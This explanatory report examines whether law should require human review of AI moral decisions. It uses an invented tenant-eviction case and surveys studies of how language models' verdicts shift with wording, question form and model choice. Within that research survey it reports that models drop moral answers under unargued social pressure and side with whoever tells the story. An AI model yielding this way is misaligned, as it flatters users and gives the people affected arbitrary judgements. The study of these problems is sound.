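# Regulatory requirements for human review of AI-made moral decisions

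## What is an AI-made moral decision, and what does it mean for a person to review it?

In human review of an AI decision, a person who can change a particular output of an AI system examines it, before or after it takes effect. Data protection law in the European Union and the United Kingdom already calls for something similar when a machine alone makes a decision with serious consequences for someone. A newer question is whether the law should also call for review because a decision is a moral one. Companies and public bodies now use AI systems to judge who has broken a rule, who is in need and who should get a second chance. Researchers have found that the systems' answers can change with the wording of the question.

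A moral decision depends on a judgement about what someone deserves, who is to blame, what is fair or how to weigh competing claims, and not only on facts or a fixed rule. For example, a landlord can use the facts to determine whether a tenant's rent is late, and the lease to determine whether a late fee is allowed. Whether the tenant deserves another month to pay is a moral question, because two people who agree on the facts and the terms of the lease can still disagree about the answer.

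Scholars tend to define moral decisions more broadly. According to *Distinct neural networks of task engagement and choice response*, psychologists take moral decision-making to cover any choice or judgement that affects oneself or others and rests on an understanding of what is morally permissible. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar take morality to concern what one ought to do, where failing to do it could justify guilt or blame. They add that when a language model fails in this way, the guilt or blame belongs to its user or developer. Calling a decision "AI-made" therefore does not imply that the machine is a moral agent.

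Snoswell and colleagues also surveyed 69 papers that test the moral competence of language models. In 52 of them, the researchers scored the models' verdicts against a reference answer. Snoswell and colleagues object that on many moral questions reasonable people disagree and no single answer is correct. The objection also applies to human review. A reviewer cannot check a judgement about what someone deserves against a correct answer, as they could with a bank's arithmetic. They have to ask whether the facts are right, whether the stated reasons are relevant, whether similar people got similar treatment, and whether a reasonable person could defend the verdict. Some verdicts fail those tests, so review can still find errors, but a reviewer's disagreement with a verdict is not enough to show that it is wrong.

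### Deciding, advising and setting the trade-off

In the simplest case, an AI system makes a decision and the decision takes effect. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses AI to judge which accounts break its rules. 凤凰网科技's *AI误删账号、人工客服缺位* (2026), a Chinese article based on New York Times reporting, describes the case of Camille Hanson, who teaches English online to nearly a million followers. In March 2026 she learned that Meta had accused her of fraud and deception and marked her accounts for deletion. She appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told her she could not appeal again. An accusation of fraud is a judgement of blame, however the software reached it. Meta's spokesman replied that its newer AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than its human staff, and that older tools had banned the five accounts the newspaper asked about.

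Governments have automated judgements of need in a similar way. South Africa's social security agency used an automated system to vet applicants for a relief grant launched in May 2020. The High Court later held the system unconstitutional and invalid, and the government has appealed, according to the legal scholar Mark Gaffley in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026).

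In other cases, the AI system advises and a person decides. In 2017, police in Durham, England, began using a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say over custody or rehabilitation. They frequently followed the tool's recommendation, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions. The EDPS concludes that where people rely heavily on such advice, the organisation should treat the system as if it were deciding alone. That seems right as a precaution, but frequent agreement alone is weak evidence of deference, since officers would also often agree with a tool that was usually correct.

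Designers can also settle a moral question less visibly, before any case arrives. In an invented example, a benefits office uses a model to screen 10,000 claims, of which 100 are fraudulent. At a cautious threshold, the model flags 60 fraudulent claims and 200 honest ones. At a more aggressive threshold, it flags 90 fraudulent claims and 900 honest ones. The second threshold catches 30 more frauds but wrongly flags 700 more honest claims, or about 23 for each extra fraud caught. No fact about the claimants shows whether that trade-off is fair. Whoever picks the threshold decides that for every claimant, usually without thinking of it as judging anyone.

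Similarly, the formula that Ofqual, the English exams regulator, used to standardise school grades in 2020 relied on each school's past results, which put consistency with earlier years ahead of each pupil's claim to be graded individually. According to the EDPS briefing, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and disadvantaged students were disproportionately affected.

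One system can combine these roles. *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that the UK's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model that picks out Universal Credit claims for review, and that the department says staff will make all the decisions. The model's selection is advice about the award, but it may already be the decision about who must go through a stressful review. Somebody still has to choose how many honest claimants to put through that review.

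### The tenant in arrears

This report uses an invented case to compare the forms of review. A woman has rented the same flat for six years and now owes two months' rent. Her working hours fell after a hospital stay, which she mentioned in a text message, and she offers to clear the debt over four months. Two years ago she also fell behind, promised to catch up by a certain date, and missed it. The landlord owns several dozen flats and has a mortgage to pay on the building. The law allows the landlord to begin eviction proceedings now or to wait.

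The landlord's letting software includes a language model, which receives the rent ledger, the messages, and an instruction to give more time to tenants who deserve it. The model decides against giving the tenant more time, on the grounds that she broke an earlier promise and her new one deserves little trust. Unless someone intervenes, the software will start proceedings at nine the next morning.

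A court may still refuse to evict her, but the filing alone can harm her. Some landlords reject every applicant with an eviction record, even though a landlord can file for any reason, lawful or not, as The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *AI Tenant Screening* (2026) points out. But her landlord has gone two months without rent and may wait four more for it.

Rental software already does similar work. The University of Sydney (2026) reports that researchers counted 57 rental technology products in Australia in early 2025, that these products increasingly vet and score applicants, and that the sector's tools also monitor tenants over time. Most screening tools return a risk score or a traffic-light rating and leave the landlord to interpret it, according to *Tenant Application Screening*, guidance from RICS, a professional body for surveyors. Georgetown Law's *The Discriminatory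 Impacts of AI-Powered Tenant Screening Programs* observes that landlords tend to follow the recommendation. So whether the model decides the tenant's case or only advises on it could easily change with how the landlord uses it, even if the software stays the same. The case could also involve a fixed trade-off, if the vendor had set the model to give broken promises more weight than illness.

### What a reviewer can and cannot put right

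Suppose first that nothing happens until the landlord approves it. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) compare a person in this position to a gate, because the process produces no decision without the person's act. This is the proper meaning of "human in the loop". The landlord opens the file, notices that the model gave no weight to the hospital stay, and declines to sign. The tenant is unharmed and may never learn what nearly happened.

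How much the landlord can correct by reviewing a decision depends on what the landlord may do besides sign it. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) borrow a model from the theory of computation in which a machine can pause to consult an outside "oracle", here a human. Arrangements differ in how far the human's answers can change the result. At one extreme, the person can only stop the machine. In a middle arrangement, the machine consults the person once, at the end, and the person's choice is the output. At the other extreme, the machine consults the person repeatedly, and each answer can change what it does next. In their example of a route planner, the driver may take or ignore a single route, pick from several, or explain that they want to visit a sibling and answer questions, after which the program might suggest a train instead. Chiodo and colleagues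 favour repeated consultation for safety but concede that its results are harder to predict.

The difference has practical consequences for the tenant. A landlord who can only accept or reject "start proceedings" may never consider the four-month plan, which could well be the fairest outcome. Approval also can't supply a fact missing from the file, so if the hospital stay came up only in a phone call, the landlord may approve in good faith. And a landlord with sixty files and ten minutes will probably approve them all. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes approval of each case as the strongest and slowest form of control, and one that decays into rubber-stamping as volume rises. For this reason, the test in data protection law is whether human involvement was meaningful, which means that the person had the authority, information and opportunity to change the outcome.

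Monitoring reverses the default, so the proceedings go ahead at nine unless somebody stops them. Baum and Laux compare the person in this role to a switch. Almost all the practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) described approval by a person as today's default, and many expected a shift to supervision. A property manager watching the morning's queue would probably notice forty filings where there are usually two, and could then halt the whole system. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends giving operators this power without risk of reprisal. The tenant's own case is harder to spot because it is a single filing with a plausible reason attached.

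A power to stop also works better against wrong actions than against wrong failures to act. Stopping the filing gives the tenant the time she wanted. But if the model had wrongly granted time to a tenant who was exploiting the landlord, stopping that decision would not start proceedings. Someone would have to decide separately to file.

The great advantage of an appeal is that the person affected starts it. The tenant can produce the hospital letter, explain why she missed the earlier date, and argue that the model's inference from it was wrong. No other form of review reliably brings in what she knows. But she must first learn that there was a decision and that she can contest it, and by then the filing may already exist. Appeals also don't correct errors in a tenant's favour, since she has no reason to contest them.

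Some landlords offer no such route. When a rental applicant named Louis failed a screening by the company SafeRent, she sent references from two landlords showing 16 years of rent paid on time or early. The management company replied that it did not accept appeals and could not override the result (Fortune, 2024). An appeal procedure does not guarantee human review either. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that users who contest a wrongful ban by Meta often find that more AI handles the appeal.

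An audit examines many cases together. The EDPS checklist suggests sampling a set share of decision logs, for example 10%, and including both favourable and unfavourable outcomes. Across several hundred tenants, an auditor might find that the model refuses extra time more often to people who write in broken English, or that it treats one broken promise as decisive regardless of what happened afterwards. A landlord approving files one at a time would be unlikely to notice either pattern. For that reason, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, separate this systemic work from real-time correction. Audits draw on data from days or weeks and lead to retraining or redesign. They are also the natural place to question a trade-off such as the fraud threshold, which a reviewer cannot see in any single file.

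An audit normally cannot help this tenant. Baum and Laux note that such delayed review changes later decisions but not the one already made. Limits that people set in advance, such as a ban on starting proceedings within three months of a hospital stay, also leave her decision unchanged if the landlord adopts them after her case. An audit counts as human review in the strict sense only where the auditors open particular files and can reverse the decisions in them. Otherwise it is part of human oversight, the wider set of arrangements by which people monitor, correct or stop an AI system.

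### How the law reaches moral decisions without naming them

The main statutes on automated decisions and AI do not use "moral decision" as a legal category. Legislators have good reason to avoid it, because Snoswell and colleagues hold that nobody can define "moral" without committing to some ethical theory, and a company needs to know whether a duty applies before it switches a system on, without waiting for a court to decide what "moral" means. Statutes therefore rely on criteria that are easier to check: the weight of the effect on a person, the system's field of use, or a subject that the law names outright. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation typically uses the first criterion and the AI Act the second. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, finds that both laws address human oversight to some extent but fall short on its quality.

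Defining moral decisions by the severity of their effects also covers many decisions that involve no moral judgement by the program. Suppose a program refuses a benefit because the claimant's income is above the statutory limit. The effect may be severe, and the EDPS briefing counts programs that only apply fixed rules as automated decision-making. But the legislature made the moral judgement when it set the limit. Review is still useful because a reviewer might find that the program used the wrong income figure, but the reviewer would not have to consider whether the claimant deserves the benefit.

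Defining moral decisions by field of use is also too broad, but in a different way. Gaube and colleagues give critical infrastructure as an example of a high-risk domain, alongside healthcare. An AI system that regulates pressure in a water main can kill people if it fails, so a person should certainly monitor it, but its ordinary operation doesn't involve judging anyone.

A rule that names a subject, by contrast, covers too little. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* quotes a practitioner who works on defence surveillance in a country whose law requires human responsibility for lethal autonomous decisions, however capable the technology becomes. Few would dispute that the choice to kill is a moral one, but a rule confined to lethal decisions does not cover an earlier judgement by the same kind of system about whom to treat as a suspect, or a decision about a tenant who asks for four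 more months.

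## How inconsistent are AI moral judgements?

The model refused the tenant more time, but the answer might have been different if the software had run the model again, if the tenant had worded her message another way, if the vendor had put the question in another form, or if the landlord had bought a product built on another model. Researchers have measured all four kinds of variation. Recent models mostly keep the same verdict when someone repeats a question or lightly rewords it. They change their verdicts more often when the form of the question changes, and different models often disagree on hard cases.

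Different verdicts are inconsistent only if the cases do not differ in any morally relevant way. If the tenant's second message mentions that she has found better-paid work, a different verdict may be right. Every experiment below therefore depends on the researchers' judgement that what they changed should not matter, and in some of them that judgement is open to doubt.

### Flip rate and entropy

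The flip rate is the share of cases in which a change that should not matter alters the verdict. If researchers reword messages from 200 tenants and the model's decision changes for 15 of them, the flip rate is 7.5%. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so they can give different verdicts on an identical question. Before interpreting the flip rate, researchers have to repeat the unchanged question and count how many verdicts change.

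Normalised entropy measures how widely a model's verdicts spread over repeated runs. If there are K possible verdicts, and pₖ is the share of runs that give verdict k, then

NE = −(1 / log K) × Σ pₖ log pₖ

The result is 0 when every run agrees and 1 when the runs divide equally among all K verdicts. Suppose a model judges a quarrel 15 times, with five verdicts to choose from. It blames one person in 12 runs and the other in three, so the shares are 0.8 and 0.2. With natural logarithms, the sum is 0.8 × 0.223 + 0.2 × 1.609, or about 0.50. Dividing by log 5, which is 1.609, gives about 0.31. That is fairly high, since a model that split its runs evenly between two of the five verdicts would score only 0.43.

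### Rewording, retelling and asking differently

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, used both measures on 2,939 everyday dilemmas. The dilemmas came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models had to say whether the narrator, the other person, everyone or no one was at fault, or that they needed more information. A fifth model then rewrote each dilemma in 11 ways, and the researchers collected 129,156 judgements.

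Some rewrites made surface edits, such as adding a remark that the weather was unusually warm. Others changed the point of view, by retelling the story in the third person or keeping the first person and removing the forum's slang. The rest added a short persuasive cue, such as a claim that all the narrator's friends agreed with them. Two people checked 100 of the rewrites and judged that all kept the core conflict. The table gives the share of verdicts that changed.

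| Model | Any difference across three identical runs | Surface edits | Persuasive cues | Change of point of view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 12.1% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 10.7% | 22.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 10.0% | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 10.6% | 27.0% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 10.8% | 24.3% |

van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat the 7.5% for surface edits as largely noise, because identical runs vary about as much. This is slightly too generous to the models. A case counted as noisy if any of three runs differed, and three runs have more chances to differ than the single run that tested each edit. For GPT-4.1 the edits changed nearly twice as many verdicts as repetition did, so trivial wording probably had some effect.

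Changing the point of view mattered more than the surface edits. In 37.9% of the dilemmas, the verdict stayed the same after the surface edits but flipped when the point of view changed. Rental software could easily make this change routinely. A tenant might write "I fell behind after my operation", and the software might summarise this for the model as "The tenant fell behind after an operation".

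Part of the 24.3% may have another cause, though, because the researchers adapted the instructions to each version of the story, replacing the forum's acronyms with plain labels for who was at fault. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that older models were highly sensitive to label changes as small as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". van Nuenen and Sachdeva also concede that a retelling can subtly alter how deliberate someone's conduct seems, which is morally relevant. The figure is therefore decent evidence that verdicts depend on how a case is presented, but weaker evidence that they depend on narrative perspective in particular.

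Verdict changes caused by persuasive cues are the hardest to count as inconsistency, because a friend's opinion is weak evidence about a quarrel. But the models sometimes responded strangely. In one dilemma, a man had questioned his girlfriend's choice to drink caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious. Three of the four models at first blamed no one. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three models switched to blaming him. Across all the rewrites, 58% of changed verdicts differed on whether the narrator was to blame at all, rather than shifting to a neighbouring verdict.

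The researchers also kept the story the same and changed how they asked about it. They normally asked for a verdict and then an explanation. When they asked for the explanation first, 22.8% of verdicts on the original dilemmas changed. When they moved the same instructions into the system prompt, where a company usually puts its standing instructions, 22.5% changed. In a larger sample of 1,200 original and rewritten dilemmas, verdicts from different structured ways of asking agreed only 67.6% of the time. When the models received the dilemma with no instructions, the share of answers that blamed the narrator alone fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and about a fifth of the answers contained no verdict.

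van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the way of asking matters more than anything in the story. Their numbers do not quite establish this. For the 1,200 dilemmas they drew equal numbers from four verdict categories, whereas in the full collection more than half of the verdicts blamed the other person, and those verdicts are by far the most stable. The smaller sample is therefore richer in fragile cases, and its flip rates look worse than they would on the full set. The bare-dilemma results have a further problem, because another model had to sort the free-form answers into verdicts, and it matched two human raters on only 48% and 56% of the answers they checked. The match was much better on the simpler question of whether the answer blamed the narrator. Still, a change in roughly one verdict in five from moving the same instructions is a lot, and a tenant would never know that it had happened.

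The four models also disagreed with each other. Any two gave the same verdict in 63% to 77% of cases, 71% on average. In disputes like these, a landlord's choice of vendor could therefore change the outcome about three times in ten.

### Why close cases flip most

Within each model, verdicts on higher-entropy dilemmas flipped more often when the researchers rewrote the dilemmas. The predicted chance of a flip, which varied by model, was 15% to 25% at an entropy of about 0.05 and 35% to 55% at 0.4. Verdicts that blamed the other person flipped 8.9% of the time. Verdicts that blamed no one flipped far more often, although the paper gives their rate as 30.2% in one place and 54.0% in another.

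The likely reason is that a small push only changes a decision when the reasons on each side nearly balance. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, expresses this in a short formula. Let θ be how strongly a model favours one course of action, from −1 to +1, with 0 as a tie. Let m be the push that comes from the wording, and let s be how gradually the model's answers shift around the tie. Two opposite wordings then lead the model to choose that course with probabilities

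σ((θ + m) / s) and σ((θ − m) / s), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

If m and s are both 0.1, then at a tie (θ = 0) the model chooses the course 73% of the time under one wording and 27% under the other. If θ is 0.5, the probabilities are 99.8% and 98.2%, so the same change in wording makes little difference.

The tenant's case is probably a close one, since her illness counts in her favour and her broken promise counts against her. A vendor could truthfully report a flip rate of 3% across all its customers' tenants while cases like hers flipped far more often. Comparing flip rates between studies is risky for the same reason, because any model will look consistent on easy questions. A flip in a close case means that two tenants with the same history can get different answers because their files were worded differently, though it may not make the verdict wrong.

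### Yes, no and doing nothing

Some of the variation is consistently in one direction. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) asked models and people to respond to realistic dilemmas. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that the first of Cheung, Maier and Lieder's four studies compared GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with 285 people from a representative American sample, on 13 moral dilemmas and 9 conflicts between self-interest and the common good.

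The models showed a strong omission bias, a preference for doing nothing over acting, even when acting would do more good. People have this bias too, but it was stronger in the models' answers to the moral dilemmas. The gap was also large in questions about helping others, according to figures in 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it only required carrying on as before.

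The four models also leaned towards answering "no". A model with this bias might answer "no" when a landlord asks whether to start proceedings against a tenant, and also when asked whether to hold off. 404 Media reports that reversing the question produced an average gap of 4.6 percentage points in people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points in the models. Cheung and colleagues found both biases again with reworded dilemmas and 474 new participants, and then with everyday quarrels in the style of the Reddit forum.

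The biases seem to come from the training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot. As Dolan describes the last study, the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 had both biases, but the raw version and a version trained instead on data from psychology experiments had neither. The study covered only one family of models, but its results suggest that companies may introduce the biases while trying to make their products behave better.

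All of those models are now old. Huang tested ten more recent ones, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, for the yes–no bias, using 20 dilemmas and 1.35 million trials. All 23 model configurations had some bias linked to the form of the question, and the newest models were not the least biased.

Huang also separated biases that an ordinary yes–no question mixes together. A model may favour the word "no", favour whichever option comes last, or tend to affirm whatever the question proposes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its reasoning mode off had a total bias of 0.91 towards "no", where 1 is the maximum, and nearly all of it came from the word and its position. GPT-5.6 Luna looked almost unbiased when Huang only reversed the question, but it had a bias of 0.42 towards affirming the proposal when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels and balanced their order. A vendor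 that tested Luna only by reversing its questions would probably have missed this bias.

Reasoning before answering helped some models more than others. It removed most of Sonnet 4.5's bias and roughly halved Luna's tendency to affirm, and Opus 5 at its maximum reasoning setting had only small biases of any kind. A simpler remedy worked well across the models. Huang let them state a decision in their own words and had a separate model record which course they chose. Two recording models from different companies agreed on 99.3% of the answers, and the decisions closely matched the models' own graded ratings.

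Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, by contrast, found that free-form answers were unstable. This is probably because they supplied only the story and often got sympathy and practical advice in return, whereas Huang asked for a decision. This suggests that the vendor of the landlord's software should ask the model what to do and why, rather than allow it only a "yes" or "no".

### Pressure and contradiction

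A model may also change its answer when told that others disagree. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, put two-option questions to nine models, then asked again, adding a claim that experts or most people favoured one of the options but giving no reasons. On moral questions, strongly worded claims overturned 37.1% of the answers that had matched the benchmark's answer key, and 36.8% of those that had not. The models were more selective on factual questions, where misleading claims overturned 31.8% of correct answers and helpful claims corrected 40.2% of wrong ones.

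Kim and Flanigan's data do not support their conclusion that models cannot tell good moral pressure from bad. Before any pressure, the models matched the moral answer key 50.3% of the time, which is no better than chance. If their first answers were unrelated to the key, there is no reason to expect pressure towards the key to work better than pressure away from it. The result does show that many models abandon a moral answer without being given an argument, so if a landlord adds that any experienced property manager would file, the model might well agree.

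The models were mostly from 2024 and 2025, and their results varied widely. Misleading claims overturned 13.1% of GPT-4o's matching moral answers and 68.2% of those from the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Asking the models to reason step by step increased the rate on average. Telling them to ignore outside opinion more than halved it, but reduced helpful corrections by about as much.

Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, tested whether models contradict themselves when a moral question is reworded. Contradiction rates ranged from negligible to 78%, depending on the scenario and the school of philosophy. Each question was posed from within one of three schools, which were deontology, which judges acts by rules, utilitarianism, which judges them by results, and virtue ethics, which looks to character. For each scenario and school, a model answered three versions of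 the question. The researchers translated the answers into formal logic, with help from Gemini and human annotators, and checked each pair for contradictions.

The 78% figure does not show that AI models reverse their moral advice 78% of the time. The models tested were Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B, which are small, openly available and far less capable than the leading systems. Three answers give only three pairs to compare, so a single answer that contradicts the other two produces a rate of 67%. The count also includes contradictions between the reasons a model gave, even where its final advice might have been the same.

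The prompts also varied the moral tension slightly, so some of the differences in the answers may be justified. A thoughtful person could answer differently if one version of the tenant's case stresses fairness to neighbours who paid on time and another stresses her recovery from illness. The study is better evidence that small models reason loosely about ethics than that any model reverses most of its verdicts.

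### Do newer models do better?

Models tested in 2026 were fairly consistent when scenarios were repeated or lightly reworded. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave 100 scenarios to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5. Between zero and seven of the 100 verdicts varied across three runs, depending on the model and its settings. Each model also gave the same verdict on both wordings in at least nine of ten pairs of paraphrases. But ten pairs is a very small sample, so a model that changed its verdict on a fifth of all paraphrases could easily give matching verdicts on nine of the ten.

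*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) compared 262 prompts with paraphrases, in questions such as whether to move a dog or a watercolour out of the rain first. It included a paraphrase only if two other models independently accepted it as equivalent, and it found no reliable shift in any of the four models tested. The paper cautions that other rewordings might still have an effect.

Agreement between models has not improved in the same way. Without extended reasoning, all five of Madur's models agreed on 79 of the 100 scenarios. On the other 21, their agreement was close to chance, and reasoning may have raised it a little. Madur also varied details such as a person's race, religion or occupation in ten scenarios. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed its verdict for at least one version of three scenarios without reasoning, and of only one with it. These numbers are tiny, but a tenant would have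 more reason to object to a verdict that changed because of such details than to one that changed because of a synonym.

Tests in which models act, rather than just answer questions, are much less reassuring. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) placed nine frontier models in three simulated jobs. In one, the model monitors an industrial plant and detects a chemical leak. It has been told to wait for legal review, but the chemicals may spread while it waits. The researchers wrote five paraphrases of each scenario at each of five levels of seriousness, and ran every combination 100 times. In the worst case, paraphrasing alone changed how often a model took the action by 99 percentage points, from almost never to almost always.

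That is the worst of 135 combinations of model, scenario and level, so it is weak evidence of what is typical. But Libert and colleagues also found that no model behaved coherently in all three jobs, and that doing well in one did not predict doing well in another. Their results may be compatible with Madur's, because they built each dilemma so that both choices were defensible, whereas every model agreed on most of Madur's scenarios. Flips should be most common when both choices are defensible. The tenant's case is more like the leak, because the software acts on the verdict and either choice is defensible.

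There is also evidence that models identify the right considerations more reliably than they reach the same verdict. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) asked eight recent models to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 short cases, then added distractions such as irrelevant details or an unrelated chat history. The number of features listed often changed, but their content stayed much the same. This consistency is a strength, and it helps balance the more pessimistic studies. It does not settle the tenant's case, because a model could list her illness and her broken promise every time and still weigh them differently between runs.

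Developers can train models to be more consistent, but a low flip rate does not prove good judgement, since a program that refused every tenant would never flip. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports that training made a model's decisions more stable when the order of presentation changed, but in 44.0% of quarrels the model still sided with whichever party told the story, compared with 45.3% before training. It also accepted the user's framing slightly more often. Showing the untrained model four carefully chosen examples reduced the side-taking to 26.8%, but the model then accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of posts, up from 5.2%.

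## Does inconsistency justify a duty of human review?

The evidence of inconsistency suggests a simple argument for compulsory review:

1. Like cases should get like treatment.
2. AI systems do not reliably treat like cases alike when they make moral decisions.
3. An arbitrary difference in treatment wrongs the person who loses by it.
4. A human reviewer would make such differences rarer.
5. Therefore the law should require human review.

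Suppose the tenant has a neighbour with exactly the same history. The software passes the neighbour's message to the model unchanged, and the model grants her more time. But the software condenses the tenant's messages into a third-person note, and the model refuses the tenant. The argument seems to fit this case perfectly, but it depends heavily on the claim that a reviewer would help.

### Are the two tenants alike, and is one of them wronged?

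Lawyers take the duty to treat like cases alike almost for granted. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007), a study of American asylum decisions, argues that consistency is fair to the parties, lets people predict results and settle without a trial, and stops officials' personal preferences from deciding who keeps their liberty or property. These reasons apply most clearly to governments. A private landlord who is lenient with one tenant out of friendship may not owe the others the same treatment. But this landlord told the software to give more time to tenants who deserve it, and can hardly defend a refusal that has nothing to do with what the tenant deserves.

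The two cases may not really be alike. If the neighbour wrote "I should have rung you before the date passed", she took responsibility, and the software may have cut an equally frank admission from the tenant's note. How someone tells a story can be morally relevant, and courts act on it. Partridge and Eldridge (1974) asked judges to sentence defendants on paper for *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study*, and conceded that meeting the defendants might have changed individual sentences. So the model may have responded sensibly to a bad summary. The landlord could check by restoring the admission to the note and running the model several times. If the refusals continue, the grammar is probably the cause.

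The measurements support the second step for close cases like this one, especially when the point of view changes. The step is weak for easy cases and light rewording, because recent models are fairly consistent there.

Whether the refusal wrongs the tenant is also debatable. The landlord could lawfully have refused both women, so the tenant had no right to extra time, and refusing her neighbour too would make them equal without helping either. Her stronger complaint is that she faces proceedings because of how a program phrased a note she never saw. If the model regularly marks down third-person accounts, she also fares worse than she would under a coin toss, which would give both women the same chance. People who need someone else to write for them, perhaps because of illness or poor English, would then be refused more often.

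### How much do human judges disagree?

In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) collect evidence that people also treat like cases differently, and they call this unwanted variation "noise". One of their examples, which involves less moral judgment than criminal sentencing, comes from an insurance company where 48 underwriters priced the same realistic cases. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2021), executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10%, but the typical difference was 55%.

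In 1974, Partridge and Eldridge gave 50 federal judges from New York, Connecticut and Vermont 20 real reports on convicted defendants, with names and dates altered, and asked them to choose a sentence for each. In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges disagreed about whether the defendant should go to prison. In an extortion case, the sentences ran from three years to 20 years with a $65,000 fine. When Partridge and Eldridge set aside the five harshest and five most lenient sentences in each case, the remaining judges still disagreed about prison in 12 cases. Long experience on the bench did not make the judges' sentences more alike. Almost all the judges were harsh in some cases and lenient in others.

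Judges may take less care when nobody will serve the sentence. But the spread of sentences was similar when Partridge and Eldridge looked only at experienced judges and familiar crimes, and they concluded that the experiment reasonably approximated real courtrooms.

In *Sentence Decisionmaking*, Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues (1981) analysed the sentences that 208 federal judges gave in 16 invented cases of robbery and fraud, each described by seven facts. Those facts explained 45% of the variation in prison terms. Differences in the judges' overall severity explained 21%, and differences in how they reacted to particular facts explained about another 23%, so the identity of the judge mattered about as much as the facts of the case. The average term was seven years, and Next Big Idea Club's summary of the book *Noise* gives a gap of 3.5 years between two randomly chosen judges in what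 appears to be the same study. Clancy and colleagues caution that such brief, invented cases indicate disagreement among judges but do not measure disparity in real sentences.

Ramji-Nogales and colleagues studied real decisions, including 133,000 by 884 asylum officers and 140,000 by 225 immigration judges. In the Miami immigration court, Colombian applicants had a 5% chance of winning before one judge and an 88% chance before another. In one regional office, officers' grant rates for Chinese applicants ranged from 0% to 68%. The applicants' claims differed, so the study lacks the control of the sentencing experiments. But clerks often assigned cases at random and each official decided many cases, so differences in the claims are unlikely to explain gaps this large. The Center for Gender & Refugee Studies' *Recent TRAC Reports Reinforce the Conclusion that Asylum Decision-Making Remains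 Arbitrary* (2017) reports that Syracuse University researchers found that the disparities persisted a decade later.

Critics of *Noise* object to inferring error from disagreement. According to a review in Prospect, the book's reasoning is that people who disagree cannot all be right, so variation must mean error. *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the book in the Michigan Law Review, adds that Kahneman and colleagues define noise as unwanted variation and so avoid asking which variation is unwanted. It asks, for instance, why lenient judges should count as the noisy ones.

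The sentencing data partly support this objection. When Clancy and colleagues asked judges what each sentence was meant to achieve, a majority named the same goal in only three of the 16 cases. Some wanted to deter other people, some to rehabilitate the offender, and some to keep the offender off the streets. Calling these differences noise understates how seriously the judges disagreed about punishment. Still, defendants do not choose their judge, so the variation can be arbitrary to them even if every judge is reasonable.

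None of these figures is directly comparable to a model's flip rate, which measures how much one model varies. The sentencing studies compared different judges, and both excluded changes of mind by the same judge. Disagreement between judges is more like disagreement between models, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that two models gave different verdicts about three times in ten. We don't have the human equivalent of a flip rate, such as how often one landlord would reach different answers after reading the same tenant's file on two different days. The human studies therefore don't show that people are less consistent than models, only that nobody can assume a reviewer will supply consistency that the model lacks.

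### Would a reviewer make treatment more equal?

Suppose the model grants time to 80% of tenants like the neighbour, who tell their own story, and to 50% of otherwise identical tenants whose story it receives as a summary. Human reviewers ignore how the story is told, but half of them are lenient and grant time in 90% of such cases, while the other half are strict and grant it in 30%. These invented figures allow a comparison of four arrangements.

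| Who decides | Own words: chance of more time | Summary: chance of more time | Chance that two such tenants get different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model alone | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| A randomly chosen reviewer decides each case afresh | 60% | 60% | 48% |
| One randomly chosen reviewer decides both cases afresh | 60% | 60% | 30% |
| A randomly chosen reviewer reconsiders each refusal | 92% | 80% | 25% |

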